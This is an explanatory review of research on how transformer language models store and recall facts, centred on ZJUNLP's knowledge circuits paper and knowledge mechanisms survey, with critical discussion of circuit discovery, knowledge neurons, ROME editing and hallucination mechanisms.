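# How language models store and use knowledge: ZJUNLP's knowledge circuits paper and knowledge mechanisms survey

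## The two papers and the question they address

A large language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text. Given the words "The official language of France is", a good model continues with "French", although that word isn't in the prompt. The answer has to come from the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Nobody wrote the fact into them by hand, and nobody can look it up like a row in a database. Researchers try to find out where and in what form the parameters hold such facts, and what happens inside a model when it recalls one. Anyone who wants to correct a false or outdated fact without retraining the whole model needs to know what to change.

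Two 2024 works from ZJUNLP, the natural language processing group at Zhejiang University in China, address this question. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on small models of the GPT-2 and TinyLLAMA families. It appeared as a preprint in May and was presented in the main track of NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reviews the literature. It appeared as a preprint in July, and the final version was published in November in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Six of the circuits paper's seven authors also co-wrote the survey. The survey cites the circuit experiments as evidence, so agreement between the two works is not independent confirmation.

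### How a transformer answers a factual prompt

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, here (France, official language, French). The prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the test is whether the model supplies the object. Wang and colleagues define knowledge the same way, saying that a model masters a piece of knowledge if its output is one of the correct answers. This definition covers only behaviour and leaves open how the model arrives at the answer.

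Both papers deal mainly with transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and an MLP, or feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. In the France prompt, the model makes its prediction at the last word, "is". "France" comes one position earlier and "language" three, so without attention neither word could affect the answer.

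Each position has a running sum, the residual stream, that every component reads from and adds to. Yao and colleagues write it as

Rₗ = Rₗ₋₁ + Σⱼ Aₗ,ⱼ + Mₗ, with R₀ = I.

Here Rₗ is the stream after layer l, Aₗ,ⱼ is the output of attention head j in that layer, Mₗ is the output of the layer's MLP, and I is the vector for the input token. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the sum at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

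Each component only adds to the stream, so its input is a sum of contributions from everything before it. This lets us draw the model as a graph. The nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the output. An edge runs from each node to every later node that receives its contribution, which connects every pair except heads in the same layer. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges said to carry out one behaviour. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025), a later paper on hallucination that builds on this work, adds that the subset should be sparse. Earlier circuit research mostly studied tasks in which the model finds the answer in the prompt and copies it, whereas a knowledge circuit has to supply a word that the prompt does not contain.

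### Observing a model and intervening on it

Wang and colleagues divide the field's methods into observation and intervention. Observation leaves the computation unchanged and translates parts of it into something a person can read. The simplest such tool, the logit lens, normalizes a component's output and multiplies it by the model's output matrix, as if it were the final layer's output. The result is a ranked list of tokens. For a head processing the France prompt, the list might begin with "French", or only with words related to "language". Two other tools must be trained. A probe is a classifier that learns to detect a property in the model's internal vectors, and a sparse autoencoder re-expresses those vectors as combinations of a few features, ideally ones a person can name.

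All of these methods can show that information is present at some point, but testing whether the model uses it there requires an intervention. Ablation removes a component or a connection, either by setting its contribution to zero or by substituting its average value. Ablating a node removes its output for the whole model, while ablating an edge removes that output for only one receiver. If the probability of "French" then falls, the removed part mattered for that prediction. Other interventions damage the input and then restore selected internal states to see which of them bring the answer back.

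According to the survey, claims about connections generally need intervention, whereas claims about a single region can rest on either kind of method. But Wang and colleagues repeat a warning from Zhang and Nanda (2023) that corrupting a prompt with random noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms, and that swapping in another subject ("The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower") is safer. Zero ablation raises a similar concern. A component may never output zero in normal use, so some of the measured damage could come from giving later components an input unlike any in training.

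### The earlier picture: facts in the MLPs

For several years the leading account placed facts in the MLPs. It goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, who pointed out that MLPs hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters and that their role was largely unexplored. Leaving out bias terms, an MLP computes

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V,

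where x is the incoming vector, K and V are matrices of learned weights, and f is a simple nonlinear function. Each row of K acts as a key: the better x matches it, the larger the resulting coefficient. Each coefficient then scales the corresponding row of V, the value, and the layer's output is the sum of the scaled values.

Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. Some patterns were shallow, such as passages ending in "substitutes", and others concerned a topic, such as television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the next word of its key's top passage in up to 3.5 percent of cases, far above chance (0.0004 percent) but still rare. A typical input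 also activated hundreds of cells per layer, and in at least 68 percent of examples the layer's top prediction differed from that of every single cell in it, so the "memory" in this account was a blend of many cells. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still gives knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the layer.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made the stronger claim that each fact belongs to a handful of "knowledge neurons", where a neuron is one key-value cell. They worked with BERT, a model that fills in blanks. For each neuron, they raised the activation step by step from zero to its actual value and added up how strongly the probability of the correct answer responded at each step. They kept the neurons that scored highly across many wordings of the same fact, which left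 an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and facts with different relations shared almost none.

Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31 percent. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the value vectors, a new answer became the top prediction in 34.4 percent of attempts, while the same edit to random neurons never succeeded. These results show that the neurons have a causal effect. Their small number is weaker evidence that only a few neurons store each fact than it seems, because the procedure adjusted its threshold until the average for each relation fell between two and five. A loss of 29 percent also leaves most of the answer's probability intact, which suggests that other parts of the model contribute much of it.

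Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, moved from neurons to whole layers and to models that write text from left to right. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. The first run is normal. The second adds noise to the subject, so that the model usually no longer gives the correct answer. The third keeps the noise but restores one internal state from the first run, and the rise in the correct answer's probability measures how much that state matters. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the effect of restoring MLPs peaked at 6.6 points and that of restoring attention at 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the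 middle layers recall facts about the subject and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

They test the conjecture with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a single matrix W, the second one in a chosen MLP. For example, the goal might be to make the model name Italian as the official language of France.

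1. The method computes a key k for the subject. It places "France" after a number of random openings and averages the activations inside the MLP at the subject's last token.
2. It searches for a value v. If the MLP put out v at that position, the model would answer "Italian". The search also penalizes changes in how the model continues "France is a", so that the rest of what it holds about France stays in place.
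3. It replaces W with Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk) and C records, from a sample of Wikipedia text, which keys commonly occur.

Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v, so the edited matrix now stores the new fact. The matrix C steers the change away from directions that other keys use. The change is called "rank-one" because the added term is the product of one column and one row, which is the simplest kind of change to a matrix.

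On a test set of false facts, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one in practically every case, and in 96.4 percent of cases when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer the higher probability in 75.4 percent of prompts, down from 78.1 percent before editing. The knowledge neuron method made the new answer more probable in only 28.7 percent of cases, barely above the unedited model's 22.2 percent. Meng and colleagues took ROME's results to confirm that the middle MLPs store facts. They also noted that an edit works in only one direction, so changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" leaves the reversed sentence as it was.

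### What unsettled it

Three papers in 2023 and 2024 challenged this account in different ways. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how a fact moves through the model rather than where it is stored. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they blocked the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions over a few neighbouring layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers.

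From this and further tests, they described recall in three steps. Early MLPs first add many associations to the vector at the subject's last token, so that by the upper layers nearly half of the vector's 50 top-ranked tokens relate to the subject. Information about the relation then reaches the last position. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers extract the matching attribute, which happened in about 70 percent of predictions. In the France example, the vector at "France" would come to hold "French" among many other associations, information about "official language" would reach "is", and a head would extract "French". In Meng and colleagues' account, attention only copied information. Geva and colleagues found that the heads often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own parameters, so some of the knowledge lies outside the MLPs. They studied only prompts that the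 models answered correctly, so their account does not extend to errors.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) challenged the inference that successful editing shows where a fact is stored. If ROME works because it changes the place where a fact is stored, it should work best on the layers where causal tracing finds that fact. They compared editing success with tracing results for each of 652 facts in GPT-J. At layer 6, the usual target for ROME, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. Editing succeeded even though many facts appeared to lie outside the layers that editing methods normally change.

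Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A strong enough signal at one layer could override what the others contribute. They conclude only that tracing and editing answer different questions, not that causal tracing is wrong. This still seriously weakens the earlier account, because ROME's success had been its most persuasive evidence. The experiments covered two datasets of short English prompts and no model larger than GPT-J, so the result may not hold for larger models.

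The most direct criticism of the thesis is *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which calls it "at best, an oversimplification". They applied the search for knowledge neurons to grammar and found that it worked just as well as it did for facts. In BERT, the search found a single neuron for every tested pairing of a noun with "these" or "those". Suppressing the neurons it found shifted probabilities but changed at most 5.2 percent of the model's choices. For facts, they cite an earlier evaluation in which the success rate of knowledge neuron edits ranged from 1.66 to 47.86 percent.

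ROME passed the basic test but failed on close variants of the edited sentence. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still described Ottawa as the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After an edit that made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs hold "token expression patterns" and no knowledge in the proper sense, and they call for the study of whole circuits. The failure with synonyms is the stronger evidence for their conclusion. The test with reversed sentences is perhaps too strict to support it alone, because models that learn "A is B" in ordinary training also often fail to learn "B is A", a weakness that Wang and colleagues discuss as the "reversal curse".

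The circuits paper starts from this dispute over whether a fact is stored in one place or in the connections between places. Yao and colleagues' conference slides open with the finding that editing knowledge neurons is not enough to overturn predictions, and the paper criticizes earlier work for treating blocks of knowledge as isolated components. The survey turns the same disagreement into two of its hypotheses, one about regions and one about connections. Earlier work was somewhat less divided than this suggests, since the key-value account already had hundreds of cells combining in each layer and ROME's account relied on attention to deliver what the MLPs recalled. But none of that work had tested whether a set of heads, MLPs and the links between them could produce a fact with the rest of the model switched off.

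## Can a small part of the model recall facts by itself?

Yao and colleagues searched for the connections that a model needs to answer one kind of question. They then set all other connections to zero and counted how many facts the remaining circuit could still recall.

### How the search works

The search uses ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), an algorithm from Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023). It begins with the model's complete graph and goes through the edges one at a time in topological order, starting at the output and working back. For each edge e, it does the following:

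1. It ablates the edge by setting its contribution to zero.
2. It runs the prompt through the altered model and computes S(e) = log G(o|s,r) − log G/e(o|s,r). Here G(o|s,r) is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer o, and G/e(o|s,r) is the same probability without the edge.
3. If S(e) is below a threshold τ, it deletes the edge for good. Otherwise it restores the edge.

Suppose the model gives "French" a probability of 40 percent. If removing an edge lowers this to 39 percent, S is about 0.025. Yao and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005, and the edge would be kept at all three. If removing the edge lowers the probability by only 0.1 percentage points, S is 0.0025 and the edge would be dropped. It would also be dropped if removing it raised the probability to 50 percent, because S would be negative (−0.22).

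Deleted edges stay deleted, so each decision affects the later ones. If two edges carry the same information, the search may delete the first because the second makes up for it, and then keep the second because nothing is left to make up for it. If the search tested them in the opposite order, it might keep the first instead.

The paper covers GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 large and TinyLlama, but it reports scores for circuits running alone only for GPT-2 medium. Searching for circuits in that model took one to two days for each type of knowledge. The paper uses a dataset by Hernandez and colleagues with 11,089 examples of 47 relations. Some relations are factual (a country's capital), and others concern common sense (the colour inside a fruit), language (the last letter of a word) or bias (the gender associated with an occupation). Yao and colleagues report scores for 14 relations, only four of them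 factual.

Their formulas define a circuit for a single triple, but for these scores they built one circuit per relation. They built each circuit from validation facts chosen because the full model already answered them correctly, then ran it on an equally large sample of test facts with the same relation.

### What the circuits scored

The measure is Hit@10, the share of facts for which the correct answer is among the ten most likely next tokens. The printed formula divides by the vocabulary size, about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2, which would make every score close to zero. The reported scores make sense only as shares of the facts tested, so the formula is probably a misprint.

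The table below shows the results for GPT-2 medium. The last column comes from a separate count, in the paper's appendix, of how many facts in the whole dataset the full model gets right, also by Hit@10.

| Relation | Edges in circuit | Circuit, validation facts | Full model, test facts | Circuit, test facts | Full model, appendix count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective antonym | 573 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 80 of 100 |
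| Word first letter | 432 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 236 of 241 |
| Word last letter | 230 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 135 of 241 |
| Object superclass | 102 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 62 of 76 |
| Fruit inside colour | 433 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 36 of 36 |
| Work location | 422 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 28 of 38 |
| Capital city | 451 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24 of 24 |
| Landmark country | 278 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 600 of 836 |
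| Country language | 329 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 24 of 24 |
| Person native language | 92 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 310 of 919 |
| Name religion | 423 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 24 of 31 |
| Occupation age | 413 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 18 of 45 |
| Occupation gender | 226 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 19 of 19 |
| Name birthplace | 276 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 29 of 31 |

On the validation facts, the average score fell from 0.98 for the full model to 0.73 for the circuits. The paper's claim that circuits keep over 70 percent of the model's performance is based on this result, although the same facts were used to build the circuits. On the test facts, the average rose slightly, from 0.44 to 0.47.

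Individual results varied widely around the averages. The circuit for country languages raised the test score from 0.16 to 0.75, while the one for fruit colours lowered it from 0.93 to 0.13. The fruit circuit also recovered only a fifth of the facts used to build it. Across the 14 relations, the circuit beat the full model on five, matched it on five and did worse on four.

Random circuits of the same size scored 0.00 on every relation, so it matters which edges remain. But random circuits are an easy baseline to beat, because a model that has lost almost all of its connections at random probably can't produce sensible text of any kind, let alone the name of a language.

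Hit@10 is also a lenient measure for relations with few possible answers. A circuit could score well on country languages by ranking the same ten widely spoken languages highest for every country, without distinguishing France from Japan. A harder test would count only the top answer, or check that the circuit gives different answers for different subjects.

### How small the circuits are

Yao and colleagues describe their circuits as less than 10 percent of the original graph. They don't give the size of that graph, but it follows from their description. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, each with 16 attention heads and one MLP, which makes 410 nodes with the input and output. Taking all pairs of nodes and subtracting those between heads in the same layer gives

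410 × 409 / 2 − 24 × (16 × 15 / 2) = 83,845 − 2,880 = 80,965.

By this calculation, the largest circuit (573 edges) has about 0.7 percent of the edges and the smallest (92) about 0.1 percent. The total can be checked against a later paper, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which lists 80,581 edges for Pythia-410m, a model with the same number of layers and heads. That is 384 fewer edges, exactly one per head, as expected because Pythia's heads don't feed the MLP in their own layer.

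The ACDC software seems to count edges more finely. Conmy and colleagues give about 32,000 edges for GPT-2 Small, while counting simple pairs would give only 11,611. The larger figure fits if each head has three separate inputs: the query and key, which determine which tokens it attends to, and the value, which determines what it copies. By this count, GPT-2 medium has about 232,000 edges, and the largest circuit has about 0.25 percent of them. The knowledge circuits paper doesn't specify which count it uses, but by either count the largest circuit is far smaller than "less than 10%" suggests. Circuit size also depends heavily on the search method, and ZJUNLP later kept 20,000 edges for GPT-2 medium using a different one.

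However, a circuit with a small share of the model's edges can still contain a large share of its parameters. A circuit that keeps one edge into an MLP and one edge out of it keeps the whole MLP, including its thousands of key-value cells and whatever facts they hold. A few dozen edges would be enough to keep all 24 MLPs. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are coarse and that the neurons inside an MLP may need separate study. They tested how few connections the model needs to retrieve facts, so their result is compatible with the older view that MLPs store most facts.

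### Do circuits beat the model by removing noise?

Yao and colleagues call the improvement on some test sets one of their most fascinating observations. They suggest that the circuits contain the relevant knowledge and that "noise from other components" may lower the full model's performance. This explanation is possible, but the evidence for it is weak.

The circuits' higher average depends on a single relation, which links countries to their languages. Without it, the full model would average 0.46 on the test facts and the circuits 0.45. The dataset has only 24 countries for this relation, so an even split would leave 12 for testing. The scores are consistent with 12 test countries if the full model got two right and the circuit nine. In that case, the higher average comes from a difference of seven countries.

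The pruning rule could also produce such gains even if the model contains no noise. It deletes every edge whose removal makes the correct answer more likely, since those edges have negative scores. For the official language of a country, some of these edges may make other reasonable continuations more likely, such as "the" or "not". Deleting them would raise the rank of language names for every country, including those in the test set, so the circuit would score higher because the search had specialized it for one kind of answer. To test the noise explanation, one could delete only the edges with negative scores from the full model and see whether it recalls more facts across many relations.

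Yao and colleagues want a circuit to reproduce the full model's behaviour, including its errors. On country languages, the circuit and the model must differ on whether the correct answer is in the top ten for at least 59 percent of the test facts. By the paper's own standard, the circuit fails to reproduce the model here, even though it scores higher.

The full model's low scores are doubtful. In the appendix, GPT-2 medium gets all 24 capitals right, so it should score 1.00 on any sample of them, but it scores 0.00 on the test capitals. For birthplaces, it gets 29 of 31 right in the appendix but scores 0.07 on the test. Yao and colleagues kept the same test scores in the conference proceedings and do not explain the gap. Different prompts might account for it, since Hernandez and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt and the circuit experiments used none. The caption of the appendix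 table also mentions a different way of sampling.

If the appendix counts are right, the circuit would outperform the full model on only one of the five relations with reported improvements, native languages. The full model would score 1.00 against the circuit's 0.75 on country languages, 0.94 against 0.57 on birthplaces, 0.72 against 0.36 on landmarks, and 0.80 against 0.40 on antonyms.

### Is there only one circuit?

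A circuit that recalls facts well may not be the only one that can. Soon after the preprint appeared, researchers also questioned how circuits are judged. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, July 2024) re-examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Miller and colleagues measured how much of the full model's preference for "Mary" over "John" the circuit recovers. The original researchers had reported 87 percent. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of whole nodes and kept the circuit's word positions, the median rose well above 100 percent. This worried them, because a circuit with a stronger preference than the full model is not a faithful copy of it. Scores also varied greatly between individual prompts.

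The kind of ablation can change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers compiled from known programs. In one, an edge carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the edge. Substituting the edge's value from another input preserves the information, so the circuit can leave the edge out. Once the definition of the correct circuit matched the ablation, all three search methods they tried, including ACDC, recovered it perfectly. Yao and colleagues used zero ablation, so their circuits probably include parts that process sentences in general as well as parts that recall the fact.

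Bayat Makou and colleagues tested uniqueness directly in June 2026. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, so after A B C D … A B C, the model should predict D. The tokens came from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, and a mixed control made a fifth condition. They took three independent samples for each condition in each model, which gave 75 circuits. Their pruning rule measured how far the whole output distribution moved from the full model's, so it did not favour the correct answer as Yao and colleagues' rule does.

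The circuits contained different edges but performed similarly. In the largest model, 21 to 27 percent of the edges appeared in all three circuits for the same band, yet a circuit from one sample was about as accurate on another sample's test data as on its own. Edges that ACDC selected for only one band helped on the other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own band. In all models but the smallest, the edges common to at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundant pathways, with small differences in the input determining which one the search keeps.

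A control experiment makes it less likely that their tests were not sensitive enough to find real differences. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorized table after another. In the six models where separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, the parts specific to one rule did not help with the other.

They also found that a common way of testing circuits inflates the scores by keeping every outgoing edge of a selected component, including edges that the search rejected. This raised the accuracy of the core shared by all five conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points. Yao and colleagues describe deleting individual edges, so their scores probably aren't inflated this way. But they report only one circuit per relation, and Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs to separate stable edges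 from accidental ones.

Copying a token is not the same as recalling a fact, so these results don't answer the question for knowledge circuits. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, also published in June. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, both far larger than GPT-2 medium, using 2,000 facts per model that the model answered correctly. For each fact, they looked for a minimal set of layers that must process the subject before the model can give the answer.

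For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the researchers passed the subject's vector only through the chosen layers. At the skipped layers in between, they inserted activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, which would favour "English". If the model still answered "German", the answer didn't depend on processing Merkel's name in the skipped layers. The search skipped as many layers as possible at each step.

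The resulting paths averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the input vector as a step. Many skipped layers, so a fact did not depend on a single layer or always on consecutive layers. When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into later layers, they found a different path for 80.1 percent of the facts in Llama and 82.7 percent in Qwen. These alternatives averaged 9.5 and 10.5 steps and ended much deeper in the model. For about a third of the prompts, the early part of one path also worked with the later part of the other. This redundancy may help explain the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found between tracing and editing.

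The search was not exhaustive, so there may be more paths. But Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the models use the alternative paths in a normal run or only when an experiment forces them to. Their paths consist of whole layers acting on the subject, so the paths cannot be compared edge by edge with the circuits from ACDC.

The evidence still supports the view that recall is distributed across many components, and it now extends to models much larger than those in the circuits paper. It does not support the idea that each fact has a single circuit, because ACDC finds one set of connections that works to some degree, and another run might find a different set. Similarly, a head can matter in one circuit and still be replaceable in the model. This caution applies to the heads that Yao and colleagues describe as moving information about the subject or responding to the relation.

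## What single cases show about recall, errors and editing

Yao and colleagues followed single prompts through a circuit to work out what its parts do. They classified attention heads by the words each head attends to and the tokens the logit lens decodes from its output. Most of their conclusions about errors and editing rest on one illustrated example each, and they measured only a few effects across many facts.

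### One fact in GPT-2 medium

Yao and colleagues' main example is the prompt "The official language of France is". They applied the logit lens after each layer at the last word, "is", and recorded where "French" ranked among all tokens. Its rank improved gradually through the early and middle layers. "French" ranked first after MLP17, the MLP in layer 17 (counting from zero), and later layers mainly raised its probability. They also averaged the rank of the correct answer over all the validation facts. This average improved gradually in both GPT-2 models, while in TinyLlama most of the improvement came within a few layers.

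In the France circuit, MLP17 receives input from three heads. L14H13 (layer 14, head 13) is a relation head, which attends to the relation in the prompt, and its output translates into "language" and "Language". L14H7 is a mover head, which carries information from "France" to the last position. Yao and colleagues don't give a role for the third head, L15H0. They found that L14H7 depends mostly on an earlier relation head, L7H14, whose output includes language names such as "Arabic". They hypothesize that L7H14 switches the mover head on.

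L14H7 could copy "France" to the last position for a later MLP to turn into "French", as some earlier studies had proposed for such heads. Or it could extract "French" from the information gathered at "France", as Geva and colleagues had described. Yao and colleagues favour extraction because the head's output already contains "French" and feeds directly into the model's final output. They also report that the logit lens gives "France" a near-zero probability at the last position in every layer. This is weaker evidence, because the logit lens can miss information that the middle layers hold in a different form from the last layer.

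They then removed each kind of head from the circuit. Without the mover head, "Italian", "English" and "Spanish" became more likely, so the circuit still produced languages but no longer matched them to the country. Without the relation head, words such as "a" and "that" became more likely. Removing heads is an intervention, so it gives better evidence than the logit lens readings, but this test covers only one prompt. They also removed the heads inside the circuit, after the search had deleted other routes that might have made up for the loss in the full model. A third kind, the mixture head, attends to both subject and relation and usually behaves like a mover head.

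Some attention heads appear in the circuits for several relations. L7H14 appears in the circuits for official languages and official currencies, and L21H12 appears in those for a city's country, a name's birthplace and a country's language. Yao and colleagues suggest calling these shared heads topic heads. If a head is used for many countries and several relations, removing it to erase one fact would probably damage others.

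### Wrong answers

Yao and colleagues illustrate hallucination with the prompt "The official currency of Malaysia is called". Both "Ringgit" and "Malaysian" become more likely before layer 15, where the mover head L15H10 extracts "Malaysian". "Ringgit" recovers somewhat in layers 20 to 22, but not enough to overtake it. They conclude that hallucinations occur when a circuit has no effective mover head or when the mover head selects the wrong information.

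It is a poor example of a hallucination, because the currency's full name is the Malaysian ringgit. "Malaysian" could be the start of a correct answer, but a test that checks only the next token would count it as an error. Yao and colleagues don't report how often wrong answers follow this pattern, or whether removing L15H10 would make "Ringgit" the top prediction.

Later work on larger models supports part of their account, that a model can have the correct answer available and still give a wrong one. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined nine Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In 16 to 47 percent of their hallucinations, the model had given the correct answer a probability of at least 0.2 at the step where it chose its answer. In the rest, which were the majority, the probability was lower. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) compares prompts about the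 same fact and finds that a model can answer correctly in one format and fail in another. Neither study shows that a mover head causes these errors.

*Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* offers a possible reason why attention goes wrong. It studies knowledge overshadowing, an error in which a common association displaces a rarer one. In one set of invented facts, five statements about a "Starfire Crystal Engine" end in "Pure Nova", and a sixth, which differs in a few words, ends in "Quantum Flux". A model makes the error when it completes the sixth statement with "Pure Nova" too.

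For the main experiments, the researchers trained Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on random tokens arranged in the same way. Early in training, the models often made this error almost every time, but by the end they almost never did. The researchers attribute this to the training loss, which at first comes mostly from the common cases. Heads that attended strongly to the distinguishing token appeared in the circuit as the error became less frequent, and some of them disappeared when it became more frequent.

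This fits the claim that errors arise when attention fails to pick up the right information, and it tracks the failure through training instead of at a single point. But the evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not remove the heads to see whether the error returned. They also list four cases where a pruned circuit gives the correct answer and the full model does not. For each case, they searched for the circuit size that most favoured the correct answer over the common one, so these cases are weak evidence about whether pruning would help in general.

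*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a different mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The Anthropic researchers replaced the model's MLPs with an approximation made of 30 million features, many of which correspond to a concept a person can name. They traced how the features influence one another, then tested the results by changing features in the original model. One group of features, active by default when a user asks a question, leads the model to say it cannot answer. Features for familiar people and topics suppress this group. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model said it could find no record of him. When the researchers activated the features for known answers, it named a sport at random.

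This mechanism may explain some hallucinations. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he did not write. Several of the features for known people and answers were active, apparently because the name was familiar. Strongly suppressing these features eventually made the model decline to answer.

Yao and colleagues describe a model that fails to recall a fact it has stored, while Lindsey and colleagues describe one that fails to decline a question it has no answer to. Each explanation can be true of different errors. The Anthropic method can't show which one applies, because it takes the attention patterns as given and doesn't explain why a head attends to one word over another. Lindsey and colleagues also say that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that many of their interventions had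 to be very strong to have an effect.

### Adding examples to the prompt

A model that answers wrongly can often answer correctly once the prompt contains an example, such as "The comparative form of small is smaller". Yao and colleagues compared circuits with and without such examples and found that the examples bring in new heads, which attend mainly to the example. They then removed these heads, and random heads for comparison, for five relations:

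| Relation | All heads | Without the new heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective comparative | 62.24 | 32.55 | 58.18 |
| Word sentiment | 89.02 | 55.50 | 88.61 |
| Phase of a substance | 78.74 | 52.85 | 71.24 |
| Occupation gender | 86.97 | 59.54 | 86.54 |
| Person's occupation | 35.17 | 23.27 | 31.60 |

This is some of the paper's best evidence about individual heads, because the effect appears in all five relations and the experiment includes a control. But the control uses random heads, which are easy to beat because they may do nothing for the task, while the search had already selected the new heads for their effect on the answer. Comparing the new heads with those that were in the circuit before the example was added would show whether the new ones matter more.

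Yao and colleagues liken the new heads to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because copying "smaller" would give the wrong comparative for any other adjective. The heads must also pass on something about the pattern, and Yao and colleagues cite earlier work in which the averaged output of a few heads conveyed which task to perform.

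### What an edit changes

Yao and colleagues also compared circuits before and after editing. They taught a model that Intel created the Platform Controller Hub, a type of computer chip. Before the edit, mover head L15H3 attended to "controller" and returned the same word. ROME, which rewrites one MLP matrix, placed "Intel" at the subject's position. L15H3 then extracted "Intel" and moved it to the end of the prompt, where it ranked first by layer 15.

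Fine-tuning only the MLP in layer 0 had a more abrupt effect. Its output favoured "Intel" so strongly that the word ranked first immediately. The researchers saw the same contrast when they edited layers 6, 12 and 18 of GPT-2 medium. Fine-tuning moved the new answer up sharply at the edited layer, while with ROME the answer peaked a few layers later.

With both methods, the edited models also wrongly answered "Intel" when asked who created Windows Server, a Microsoft product. Yao and colleagues suggest that edits may add a signal to the circuit without changing what the model has stored. This would help explain why Hase and colleagues found that editing success doesn't depend on where a fact seems to be stored. But one unrelated question can't show how widely the new answer spreads, and the comparison doesn't test whether the model still stores the old fact.

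### Questions that need two facts

Edits also fail when a question needs the new fact as one of several steps. Yao and colleagues edited a model to make China the home country of the French designer Thierry Mugler. The original model had correctly given the capital and currency of his home country, but the edited model answered "China" to both questions. The mover head that had extracted the final answer in the original circuit extracted "China" after the edit.

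It is unclear whether the original model worked out the country first. GPT-2 and TinyLlama could still answer correctly when Yao and colleagues deleted the words for the first step, leaving in effect "the capital city of Thierry Mugler". A model might do this by linking the name directly to Paris. There is stronger evidence of an intermediate step in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Lindsey and colleagues gave it a prompt about "the capital of the state containing Dallas" and replaced its features for Texas with those for California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route.

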